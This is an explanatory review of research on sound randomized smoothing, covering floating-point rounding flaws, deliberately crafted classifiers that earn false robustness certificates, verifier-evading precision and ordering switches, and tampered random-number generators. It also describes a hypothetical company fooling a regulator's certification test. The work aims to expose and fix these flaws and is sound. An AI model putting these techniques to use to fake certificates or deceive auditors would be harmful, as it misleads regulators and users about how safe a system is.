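# Voráček and Hein on sound randomized smoothing and l1 certification

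## What does a randomized smoothing certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing is a method for protecting an image classifier, a program that gives each image a label such as "dog" or "truck", against small deliberate changes to its input. A computer adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The method also produces a certificate, which states that no change within a certain distance of the image can alter that label. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that such certificates can be false on a real computer, because computers round the result of every addition. It also gave a procedure that restores the guarantee for images and takes almost no extra time. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voráček and Hein,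 2023) obtained larger certificates for one measure of distance, l1, by using the fact that every pixel of a valid image has a value between 0 and 1.

Václav Voráček wrote his doctoral thesis, *Certified Adversarial Robustness With Domain Constraints* (2025), at the University of Tübingen under Matthias Hein, the Bosch-endowed Professor of Machine Learning there. The thesis brings together both results and a third, a faster way of computing the certificates.

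### Adversarial examples and defences without proof

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a different answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's error, and found changes that a person could hardly perceive. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the problem was not specific to one training run. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

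Researchers proposed many defences and tested them by attacking them, which turned out to be a poor test. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences, all from one conference and none with a proof, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some defences, for instance, cleaned the image before passing it to the network, in a step with no usable gradient. The attackers ran that step as usual but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

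Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, whose inventors had already tried attacks tailored to them. They insisted that nobody could automate such attacks, a judgement that has not held up well. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), including Tramèr, set AI agents to attack defences on their own. The agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of those written as exercises.

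Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. A certificate is meant to show this for every change up to a stated distance, including changes that attacks not yet invented would find. The certified label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

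### Two ways to measure a change

In an image of three pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, an attacker might change the values by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. If the attacker instead changes a single pixel by 0.3, both distances are 0.3. A change spread over many pixels is much larger in l1 distance than in l2 distance.

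Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate l2 distances using real images, whose pixels have 256 levels. An l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, change ten pixels by 80 levels each, or change a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. In l1 distance, the first change has size 1 and the last about 31. A certified radius therefore means little unless the distance is specified. The rest of this section covers Gaussian noise, which naturally suits l2, although uniform noise works better for l1.

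### The theorem for Gaussian noise

The starting point is an ordinary classifier F, the base classifier. The noise adds to each pixel an independent random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the label that F gives most often to noisy versions of the input x. Write p for the probability of that label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is greater than 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

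R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The certified radius is therefore 0 if F gives the same label to 50% of the noisy copies, about σ at 84%, and about 2σ at 97.7%. When there are more than two labels, using the runner-up's probability q gives a slightly larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The usual practice is to assume the worst case, q = 1 − p, which gives the simpler formula.

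Randomized smoothing works because the noisy copies of nearby images overlap. If two images x and x′ are close compared with σ, most of the noisy pictures that could have come from one could just as well have come from the other. F receives only the noisy picture, so the frequencies of its labels cannot differ much between the noisy copies of x and those of x′. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a paper from November 2026, still derives its bounds from this overlap and describes Gaussian noise as a well-known choice for images.

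To turn the overlap into a number, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible F. Fix a change δ of length d. Among all base classifiers that give label A with probability p around x, which one gives it least often around x + δ? An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, supplies the answer: the one that cuts the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and assigns A to everything on x's side. For this F only one dimension matters. The boundary lies at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and moving the image by d uses up d of that margin. The probability of A after the move is

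Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above 1/2 exactly as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.994 and σ = 0.5, for example, the worst case after a move of 0.5 is a probability of about 0.94, after a move of 1.0 it is about 0.70, and a little beyond 1.25 it drops below one half. Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The radius is tight because the worst case is a valid base classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that for any change longer than the radius, some F with the same p has a smoothed answer that flips. A larger certificate requires another fact, either about F or about which inputs an attacker can use.

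The proof does not depend on the internal structure of F, so in 2019 smoothing could certify networks big enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Other certification methods have to analyze the network itself, and none of them could handle networks of that size at the time. But a valid certificate can still be useless, since the radius is large only if F predicts the same label under heavy noise. There is no particular reason to expect this of a network trained only on clean photographs, so Cohen and colleagues trained F on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists this dependence on noisy training as a limitation of the method.

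A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. At radius 0.5, Cohen and colleagues did best on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, where they certified 49% of the test images and the smoothed classifier was right on 67%. At radius 3.0, the best σ was 1.0, where they certified 12% and the classifier was right on 44%.

### Estimating p from samples

For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, so the standard procedure estimates it:

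1. Run F on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the commonest label as the guess A.
2. Run F on a fresh batch, typically 100,000 copies, and count how often it returns A. The batch has to be fresh, because the copies that selected A would flatter it.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p: a number that exceeds the true p with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
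4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A with the radius that the formula gives for the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The certificate is false only if the bound came out too high. The 0.001 failure probability applies to the procedure, so 1,000 images should yield at most one false certificate on average. Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that it is not the probability that a particular certificate, once issued, is false.

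How large the radius comes out depends on the bound. Voráček and Hein work with a case where σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n samples between 0 and 1 exceeds its true mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2t²n). Setting this probability equal to α and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(1/α) / 2n) = √(6.908 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0059.

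The observed frequency is 1, so the lower bound on p is about 0.994. Φ⁻¹(0.994) is about 2.52, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26.

The standard choice, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution instead. It is the smallest p for which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability at least α. If all n samples agree, that probability is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n), here about 0.99993. With the same observations, the radius rises to about 1.9.

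A unanimous count is the best possible result, so 1.9 is the largest radius that can be certified with this σ and this number of samples, even if F returned the same label for every possible input. Taking more samples raises the limit slowly, from about 1.6 with 10,000 copies to about 2.2 with a million. Because of this limit, plots of certified accuracy against radius fall abruptly to zero there.

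Voráček found that even the Clopper–Pearson bound is looser than necessary. When the true p is above α^(1/n), the bound can never exceed p, so the procedure never errs, although it is permitted to err 0.1% of the time. A slightly randomized version errs at exactly the permitted rate and gives strictly better certificates. Voráček also adapted the number of samples to the image, since ten noisy copies may be enough to show that a point cannot be certified, making the remaining 99,990 unnecessary.

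The theorem applies to the smoothed classifier, which uses exact probabilities, but a working system has to vote with a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues use a prediction procedure that abstains when the vote is too close and returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still push the vote towards a tie and make the system abstain. The certificate therefore protects users against a changed answer within the radius, but does not guarantee that the system will answer.

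### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes nothing about how F works internally, and F may be random, but its answer to each query must not depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that breaks this rule by returning 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. Certifying it early would give a large radius for an answer that later changes everywhere.

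The noise samples must also be independent draws from the normal distribution. Software instead generates pseudo-random numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule, so the probability statement is, strictly speaking, unjustified. Voráček and Hein regard cryptographically secure generators as a reasonable substitute, because no efficient statistical test can distinguish their output from true randomness more than negligibly better than guessing.

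The probabilities used in the certificate must also be calculated over all noisy copies, including any that are discarded. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs before the vote. If a label wins 90% of the remaining votes, the probability that a noisy copy survives and receives that label is only 0.09, and the proof controls this probability. If one other label takes the other 10% of the votes, its probability is 0.01, and the runner-up formula supports a radius of only about 0.25 for σ = 0.5. Putting p = 0.9 into the formula that uses only the top label's probability would give an unsupported radius of 0.64.

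Finally, the theorem assumes real numbers and exact addition. A computer stores each value with a fixed number of digits and rounds every sum, so the noisy picture that F receives is never quite x plus noise. The differences are only around the eighth decimal place in the usual format, but Voráček and Hein found that they can reveal which image the noise was added to. A classifier that exploits this can treat the two overlapping clouds differently, so the error in a certified radius can be much larger than the rounding error.

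## How can rounding errors make a certificate false?

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Because the number of digits is fixed, the numbers a computer can store are close together near zero and further apart as they grow. This uneven spacing can reveal which image the computer added noise to.

### What rounding does to a sum

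Voráček and Hein explain the problem in a toy 8-bit format, with one bit for the sign, three for the exponent and four for the binary digits after the leading 1. The storable numbers are 0.125 apart between 2 and 4, 0.25 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.5 apart between 8 and 16. To add two numbers, the computer brings them to the same exponent, adds them and rounds the result to the nearest storable number. If two are equally near, it rounds to the one whose last bit is 0.

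The exact sum of 6.5 and 4.75 is 11.25, which is halfway between 11 and 11.5, and the rule for ties rounds it to 11. Since 6.5 + 4.5 is also 11, two different amounts of noise added to the same starting value give the same result.

Other results never occur. To get from 6.5 to 2.125, the computer would have to add −4.375, which the format cannot store. The nearest numbers it can store are −4.5 and −4.25, which lead to 2 and 2.25. So anyone who sees 2.125 knows that it is not a noisy version of 6.5, although the format can store 2.125 and it could be a noisy version of another number. The usual 32-bit format has 23 digits after the leading 1 instead of four, which makes the gaps between numbers far smaller but does not remove them.

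### A false certificate from one pixel

A classifier can check for such gaps with one subtraction and one addition. For a fixed number a, Voráček and Hein define

F_a(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x, and 0 otherwise,

where the computer rounds after each step. In exact arithmetic F_a would always return 1. In the toy format with a = 6.5, the input 2.25 passes: subtracting 6.5 gives −4.25, and adding 6.5 gives 2.25 again. The input 2.125 fails, because 2.125 − 6.5 rounds to −4.5 and the way back ends at 2. A result that Reiser and Knuth published in 1975 guarantees that, with rare exceptions, every number that arises as a plus noise passes.

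Their demonstration uses a fairly bright pixel, a = 210/255, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of a pass the test. As in the previous section, this unanimous vote gives a certified radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the tighter bound. The certificate therefore covers the black pixel, 0, which is only 0.82 away. But when the computer adds the same noise to 0, only about 46% of the results pass, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0.

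The figure of 46% follows from the spacing of floating-point numbers. Noise values above roughly 0.32 come through the round trip unchanged because subtracting 210/255 leaves a number small enough to keep all the digits. Most values close to zero have finer digits than the difference can hold, so they come back changed. With 100,000 samples, 46% is about 25 standard errors below 50%, too far for a classifier that really passes half the time to produce by chance.

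The example does not depend on a unanimous vote. Voráček and Hein also centred the noise on 200/255 while leaving the test at 210/255. The smoothed classifier still returned 1 at 200/255, and the certificate covered every pixel level from black to white, including black, where the output is 0.

### From one pixel to a whole image

The same function works on images if it uses only the value at one position. A stronger version, G_a, compares the input with a reference image a and returns 1 only if every value passes its own test. Voráček and Hein applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies the reference image at a radius of about 3.81.

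They then took each image in the test set as the reference and raised its values at 512 random positions by one level, 1/255. This changes the image by an l2 distance of √512/255, just under 0.09. At most 20% of the noisy copies of the changed image passed, so the smoothed answer flipped at less than a fortieth of the certified radius, without any search for an adversarial change.

G_a recognizes only one image, so Voráček and Hein combined many such tests to get a classifier that looks accurate on a whole test set. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. The classifier returns 1 if the noisy picture could have come from one of the listed images of class 1. Otherwise, it checks the listed images of class 0 and returns 0 if one matches. It labels a picture that matches neither list by the first colour value alone, returning 1 if that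 value is above 127/255 and 0 if not.

Randomized smoothing certifies all 1,000 images with the correct label at radius 3, yet each has an adversarial example at an l2 distance of about 0.97. The same two steps produce every example. The first lowers every value except the first by 1/255, so the image no longer matches its entry in the list. The second moves the first value by 240/255 in the direction that makes the label wrong.

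This change can push values outside the range from 0 to 1, for example when it lowers a value that is already 0. The proposition allows such values, and the certificate covers every input within the radius, whether or not it is a valid image. Someone who can submit only valid images could not always use this recipe. The one-pixel example avoids this limitation because 210/255 and 0 are both valid pixel values.

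### Why such small errors matter so much

Voráček and Hein measured how much the noisy copies of nearby images still overlap after rounding. For a pixel value a, they looked for a value b, at most two levels away, that would make noisy versions of a as easy as possible to distinguish from those of b. With σ = 1 and a at least 5/255, they could always find a b that could have produced fewer than 99% of the noisy versions of a.

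A single value gives little away, then, but an image has thousands of them, each with its own independent noise. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are bright enough, the probability that a noisy copy could also have come from the neighbouring image is at most

0.99^1536 ≈ 0.0000002,

or 2 in 10 million. Even among 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that a single one could have come from the neighbour is only about 2%. In exact arithmetic the two clouds would share roughly 88% of their probability, because the images are only about 0.3 apart. After rounding they are almost disjoint, and a classifier can answer as it likes on one without affecting its answers on the other. The vote at the first image then carries almost no information about the vote at the second.

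Randomized smoothing grew out of differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that this kind of leak, through the least significant digits of the noisy numbers, could undo that protection.

Voráček and Hein built all of these classifiers to deceive, and they did not show that any ordinary trained network receives a false certificate. When they certified trained networks with the standard procedure and with their own sound one, they found no substantial difference. They point out that linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), the usual parts of a neural network, are enough to build the classifier that recognizes a list of images. This proves that such a network can exist, but it is weak evidence that training would ever produce one. The main reason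 to take the problem seriously is that someone could build such a network on purpose.

### Faking a certificate

Voráček and Hein imagine a company that has to show an agency how robust its classifier is, and that knows the test images in advance. When the company smooths the deceptive classifier, the share of votes for class 1 is close to 0 or 1 on images near the test set. Elsewhere it is near one half, because a single noisy colour value decides each vote. The company can therefore use the deceptive classifier when the share is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and an ordinary neural network otherwise. The combined system would have excellent certificates on the test set and behave normally for customers.

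Voráček and Hein compare this scheme to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. The scheme fails under the sound procedure. It also fails if the agency keeps its test images secret, because the classifier recognizes only images on its list.

Voráček and Hein expected European agencies to evaluate certified robustness because the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, required a certain level of adversarial robustness in safety-critical applications. The Act has since become law, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, it applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028. The robustness requirement is among the rules for "high-risk" systems, which the EU has postponed. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that these rules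 will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2028 for the others. The requirement is therefore not yet in force, and it is not yet clear whether agencies will ask for certificates of this kind.

### Rounding in the radius itself

Rounding errors can also occur when a program calculates the certified radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for cases where the computed radius is slightly too large. For a linear classifier, which divides the input space with a flat boundary, a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to that boundary. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then searches many neighbouring floating-point numbers for one that lies across the boundary but still counts as inside the radius.

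On random linear classifiers the attack succeeded about half the time, which makes sense if rounding is as likely to raise the radius as to lower it. For that figure, they also measured the attacker's change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the change instead, the rate fell to around 5%. They also attacked programs that verify neural networks. One of these, which uses an optimization method called mixed-integer programming, wrongly verified 1,531 of 9,671 attacked images for a normally trained network. For this test they used only the more lenient floating-point measurement.

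Unlike the work on deceptive classifiers, these attacks succeed against ordinary models, but the violations are usually tiny. In one example, the certified radius and the size of the successful change agree to twelve decimal places. A user who cares about changes of size 1 is barely affected if the true limit is 0.9999999. By contrast, the false certificates of Voráček and Hein fail for changes well below the certified radius.

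Jin and colleagues also reported successful attacks on randomized smoothing for up to 21.11% of handwritten digits. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and raised two objections. First, Jin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the classifier gives a simple majority of noisy copies the wrong label. The certificate concerns exact probabilities, so an attacker would need a confidence bound to show that the smoothed classifier's answer has changed. Second, the attack tries many candidates for each image and needs only one to change the majority label, which will sometimes happen by chance.

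Both objections seem right, and the reported numbers fit them. The 21.11% success rate comes from the heaviest noise, with votes of only 100 copies and 1,000 candidates per image. With 10,000 copies the rate drops to 4.79%, as expected if unsteady votes cause much of the effect. With the lightest noise and 10,000 copies, the attack worked on one image out of 2,115, which is within the 0.1% failure rate the procedure permits. Jin and colleagues concede in an appendix that they did not study how their success rate relates to that permitted failure rate. This leaves both objections unanswered, and the experiment does not establish that rounding breaks smoothing for ordinary networks.

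### Is rounding harmless for Lipschitz certificates?

Some certifiers use no random noise and instead bound how fast the network's scores can change, using a number called a Lipschitz constant. If the winning label leads every other label by more than this constant times the radius, no change to the input within the radius can alter the label. Voráček and Hein expected rounding to matter little for these certifiers. Networks designed for this method have small Lipschitz constants, so an error of around 10⁻⁸ in one layer should not grow much in the next, and a program can track the errors.

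Later work supports this for ordinary networks but not for networks that an adversary has prepared. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that an existing certifier could round a Lipschitz constant down to 0, which made it certify every output at every radius. Their toy network had two weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, near the smallest numbers that the format stores at full precision. (They also produced adversarial examples for 8,682 certified test images, but a programming bug caused those false certificates.) They wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions and proved its code correct, assuming that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

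In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested that assumption on three networks. For the ordinary versions of these networks, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii researchers normally use, it found no valid image that refuted a certificate for a test image.

Murray then altered the weights. In the network for handwritten digits, the alteration adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two steps very nearly cancel and the Lipschitz constants do not change. In floating-point arithmetic, the huge intermediate numbers make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy falls only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but some certificates are now false at the normal radius. The results were worse for clothing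 pictures (Fashion-MNIST) and for CIFAR-10. In the table, the last two columns refer to the unaltered networks.

| Images | Radius | False certificates found after tampering | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 24 (0.25%) | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 (2.5%) | 83.65% | 82.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 (7.9%) | 46.12% | 18.90% |

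The search may have missed some false certificates, so the counts are minimums. All the images involved have ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so accepting only such images would not have prevented these false certificates.

A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent false certificates, because it describes the network under exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Voráček and Hein were right that a program can track these errors. Murray's method does so in milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the searches refuted. But on CIFAR-10 the certified share fell by more than half, and extra measurements at higher precision brought it back only to 32.95%.

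### When the deployed network is a different one

Even a certifier that handles its own rounding correctly may analyze a network that behaves differently from the one deployed. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added hidden switches to a digit classifier so that its behavior depends on the computer running it. One switch calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or gives wrong answers, with 0.11% accuracy.

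Another switch depends on the order of addition. It adds 512 ones, then a very large number, then subtracts the large number. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the large number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Graphics processors often split up long sums, so the order can vary between machines and even between runs. Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, and all ten missed both the precision switch and the order switch. However, none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered the order switch, and these networks, like the earlier ones, were built to mislead verifiers.

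Randomized smoothing avoids part of this problem because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one whose internal sums contain many rounding errors. But the certificate applies only to the classifier that ran during certification. If a company certifies a network at one precision and deploys it at another, the deployed network is a different base classifier, and the certificate does not cover it even if the noise procedure is sound.

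## How can smoothing be made sound on a computer, and at what cost?

Voráček and Hein's procedure never adds noise to a pixel in floating-point arithmetic. They considered two ways of showing that rounding errors, which are about 10⁻⁸ in the usual 32-bit format, are too small to change the vote, but rejected both.

### Two remedies that fall short

The first remedy assumes the worst case, in which rounding may change every value in every noisy copy by up to the size of the rounding error. A copy would count as a vote for label A only if F returned A under all such changes. Checking this requires a bound on how fast F's output can change as its input changes, and the simplest bound for a deep network is the product of the bounds for its layers. For the networks that researchers usually smooth, Voráček and Hein put this product between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. Even the smallest of these bounds allows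 a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ to change the output by 10²², so no copy would pass the check.

The second remedy rounds each noisy value to a much coarser grid, with steps of about 0.01, before F receives it. This removes the last digits, which could reveal the original image. An error of 10⁻⁸ can still change the rounded value if the noisy value lies almost exactly halfway between two grid points, but this happens for only about one value in a million. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so about 99.7% of its noisy copies are safe, and a program could count the rest as votes against the certified label. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so only about 86% of its noisy copies are safe. No label could then get more than 86% of the votes, which would limit the certified radius to about 1.1σ. In 16-bit arithmetic, where errors are around 10⁻⁴, almost no copies would be safe.

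Rounding afterwards also does not control errors in the noise itself. Software libraries produce normal random numbers by transforming uniform ones in floating-point arithmetic, so the noise is slightly wrong before it is added to an image. Voráček and Hein do not present an attack that exploits this, but they wanted to avoid a vulnerability similar to the one Mironov used in his 2012 attack on differential privacy, which exploited the sampler for another kind of noise.

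### Drawing the noisy pixel directly

Their procedure keeps the coarse grid and treats rounding as part of the classifier. F then receives only grid values, and a program can calculate the probability of each one in advance, to any precision. The program can therefore draw the rounded result directly instead of drawing normal noise, adding it and rounding the sum.

Suppose pixels have levels from 0 to 255 and the grid consists of the whole numbers from −k to 255 + k. For a pixel with level x, the probability of the grid value a is the probability that exact Gaussian noise would take x to within half a level of a:

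P(a) = Φ((a + ½ − x)/σ) − Φ((a − ½ − x)/σ).

The lowest and highest values also receive all the probability beyond them. If σ is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 127.5 levels, a pixel has about a 0.3% chance of keeping its exact level.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the cumulative probabilities for noise around 0 with high-precision software, multiply them by 2⁶⁴ and store them as a table of whole numbers.
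2. For each value in the image, draw a random whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and find its place in the table. This gives the noise as a whole number of levels.
3. Add the pixel's own level and clip the result to the grid.
4. If any draw lands exactly on a table boundary, count the whole copy against the certificate.
5. Otherwise run F on the copy. Calculate the bound on p and the radius from the votes as usual.

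The third step works because pixel levels are whole numbers. Rounding x plus the noise gives the same result as rounding the noise and then adding x, so one table works for all 256 levels, and a computer adds whole numbers exactly.

The fourth step deals with the only remaining inaccuracy. Each 64-bit number stands for a short interval of real numbers between 0 and 1. If a boundary lies inside that interval, an exact draw could have given either of two neighbouring grid values, and the program cannot determine which. Every other draw gives exactly the right value.

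The Gaussian theorem applies unchanged because it holds for every base classifier, including one that rounds its input to the grid and then applies F. The table gives each grid value the probability it would have if a computer with exact arithmetic added Gaussian noise and rounded the result. The trick from the previous section, where a classifier looks for numbers that cannot arise from a particular pixel level, no longer works because every pixel level can produce every grid value.

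The certificate applies to the smoothed version of the rounded classifier, so a deployed system has to use the same grid and sampler. The choice of k affects accuracy but not soundness.

### How often can a draw be ambiguous?

With k = 7.5 × 255, the table has about 4,080 boundaries, fewer than 2¹². The probability that one draw lands on a boundary is therefore at most 2¹²/2⁶⁴. Certifying an ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies takes 150,528 × 100,000 draws, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁰, which is less than 2³⁴. Adding up the probabilities gives

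2³⁴ × 2¹² / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁴⁶⁻⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹⁸ ≈ 0.000004.

So the chance of drawing any ambiguous sample is at most about 4 in a million, far below the 1 in 1,000 chance of error that the statistical estimate already allows. The program recognizes these draws and counts them against the certificate, so they can make the radius slightly smaller but do not add to the risk of a false certificate.

### Accuracy and time

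Voráček and Hein compared the two procedures on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using existing networks trained for smoothing and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives the certified accuracy at several radii.

| σ | Procedure | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Sound | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.600 | 0.466 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Standard | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0 | 0 |
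| 0.5 | Sound | 0.708 | 0.618 | 0.502 | 0.410 | 0.338 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | Standard | 0.706 | 0.618 | 0.502 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.174 |
| 1.0 | Sound | 0.512 | 0.448 | 0.380 | 0.316 | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| 1.0 | Standard | 0.516 | 0.448 | 0.378 | 0.316 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

One image changes a result by 0.002, so the results never differ by more than two images. In further CIFAR-10 tests with only 10,000 copies, the largest difference was five images, in favour of the sound procedure. The differences go in both directions, as expected from two random samples.

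The cost in time depends on whether each image gets its own noise. These are the seconds per image on one graphics processor, with 100,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet:

| Images | Standard | Sound, reused noise | Sound, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Generating fresh noise for each image is slow because the program has to look up every value of every noisy copy in the table, or 1.5 billion lookups for one ImageNet image. Voráček and Hein regard this as an implementation issue. They avoid it by drawing a batch of noise once and applying it to every test image before drawing the next batch. Calculating the table takes another four to six minutes, but only needs to be done once.

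Reusing noise leaves the failure probability for each image at 0.001, but the failures are no longer independent. An unlucky set of noise could produce many false certificates at once, while most sets produce none. The people who build the classifier must also not know the noise in advance, because they could train F to do well on those 100,000 patterns, and the votes would then be poor evidence of how F behaves on fresh noise.

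The sound procedure also corrects the one-pixel example. It certifies a radius of only 0.6 around the bright pixel, so the black pixel 0.82 away is now outside the radius. This radius corresponds to a bound on p of about 0.88 instead of nearly 1. For the classifier that recognized 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the known adversarial examples now lie outside the certified radii.

### Inputs that are not on a grid

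Images suit this method because their values already lie on a grid. Rounding to even a slightly different grid, with steps of 1/256 instead of 1/255, would require the program to calculate 256 times as many probabilities. For real-valued inputs, such as sensor measurements, a shared table does not work because shifting a grid value by an arbitrary real number takes it off the grid.

Voráček and Hein suggest two workarounds. The program can compute separate probabilities for each input value, which gives the largest radii the theorem allows but is slow for large inputs. A two-level grid would reduce the work to one probability per value, but F would receive a very coarse version of the input.

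Alternatively, the program can move the input x to the nearest grid point x′, certify a radius r there and subtract the distance between x and x′. Every point within r − ‖x − x′‖ of x is also within r of x′, so the smaller certificate is valid. For an input of 3,072 values and a grid with steps of 1/1000, each value moves by at most 1/2000, so the radius shrinks by at most √(3072/2000²) ≈ 0.028. Voráček and Hein give 0.055, which is twice the correct figure. A finer grid reduces the loss.

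### Where do the fair coins come from?

The only remaining assumption is access to 64 independent tosses of a fair coin for each draw. In practice, a pseudo-random generator supplies the tosses. Voráček and Hein assumed in their timing tests that the standard generator in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, was good enough.

The assumption matters if someone can tamper with the generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, and ran the standard procedure on 500 CIFAR-10 images. NumPy makes each normal random number from 64 random bits, one of which sets the sign. When they forced all the noise to be positive, 18% of the images that kept their label received a radius more than twice the one obtained with the unaltered generator. For one image the radius was 81 times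 too large, but the largest possible radius in their set-up was about 0.8, so the radius from the unaltered generator must have been below 0.01.

A milder version, which changed the sign only some of the time, more than doubled the radius for 5% of images. The tests that the US standards agency NIST recommends for random number generators can detect this version, but the three most effective tests needed more than 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's recommended minimum for them is 100.

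The sound sampler does not prevent such attacks. The sign trick would hardly affect it, because NumPy takes the sign from one of the lowest bits, which almost never changes the result of a table lookup. But an attacker who knew about the table could tamper with the highest bit instead.

A cryptographically secure generator would remove the worry about predictable numbers, but not about tampering. Dahiya and colleagues point out that PyTorch's generator uses a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed, and that a careful cryptographic design can take several thousand instructions per number. The 9.87 seconds above therefore do not include the time needed for secure randomness. Reusing noise would reduce that time, since the program would have to generate the numbers for 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, about 307 million, only once for the whole test set.

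### An earlier method with whole numbers

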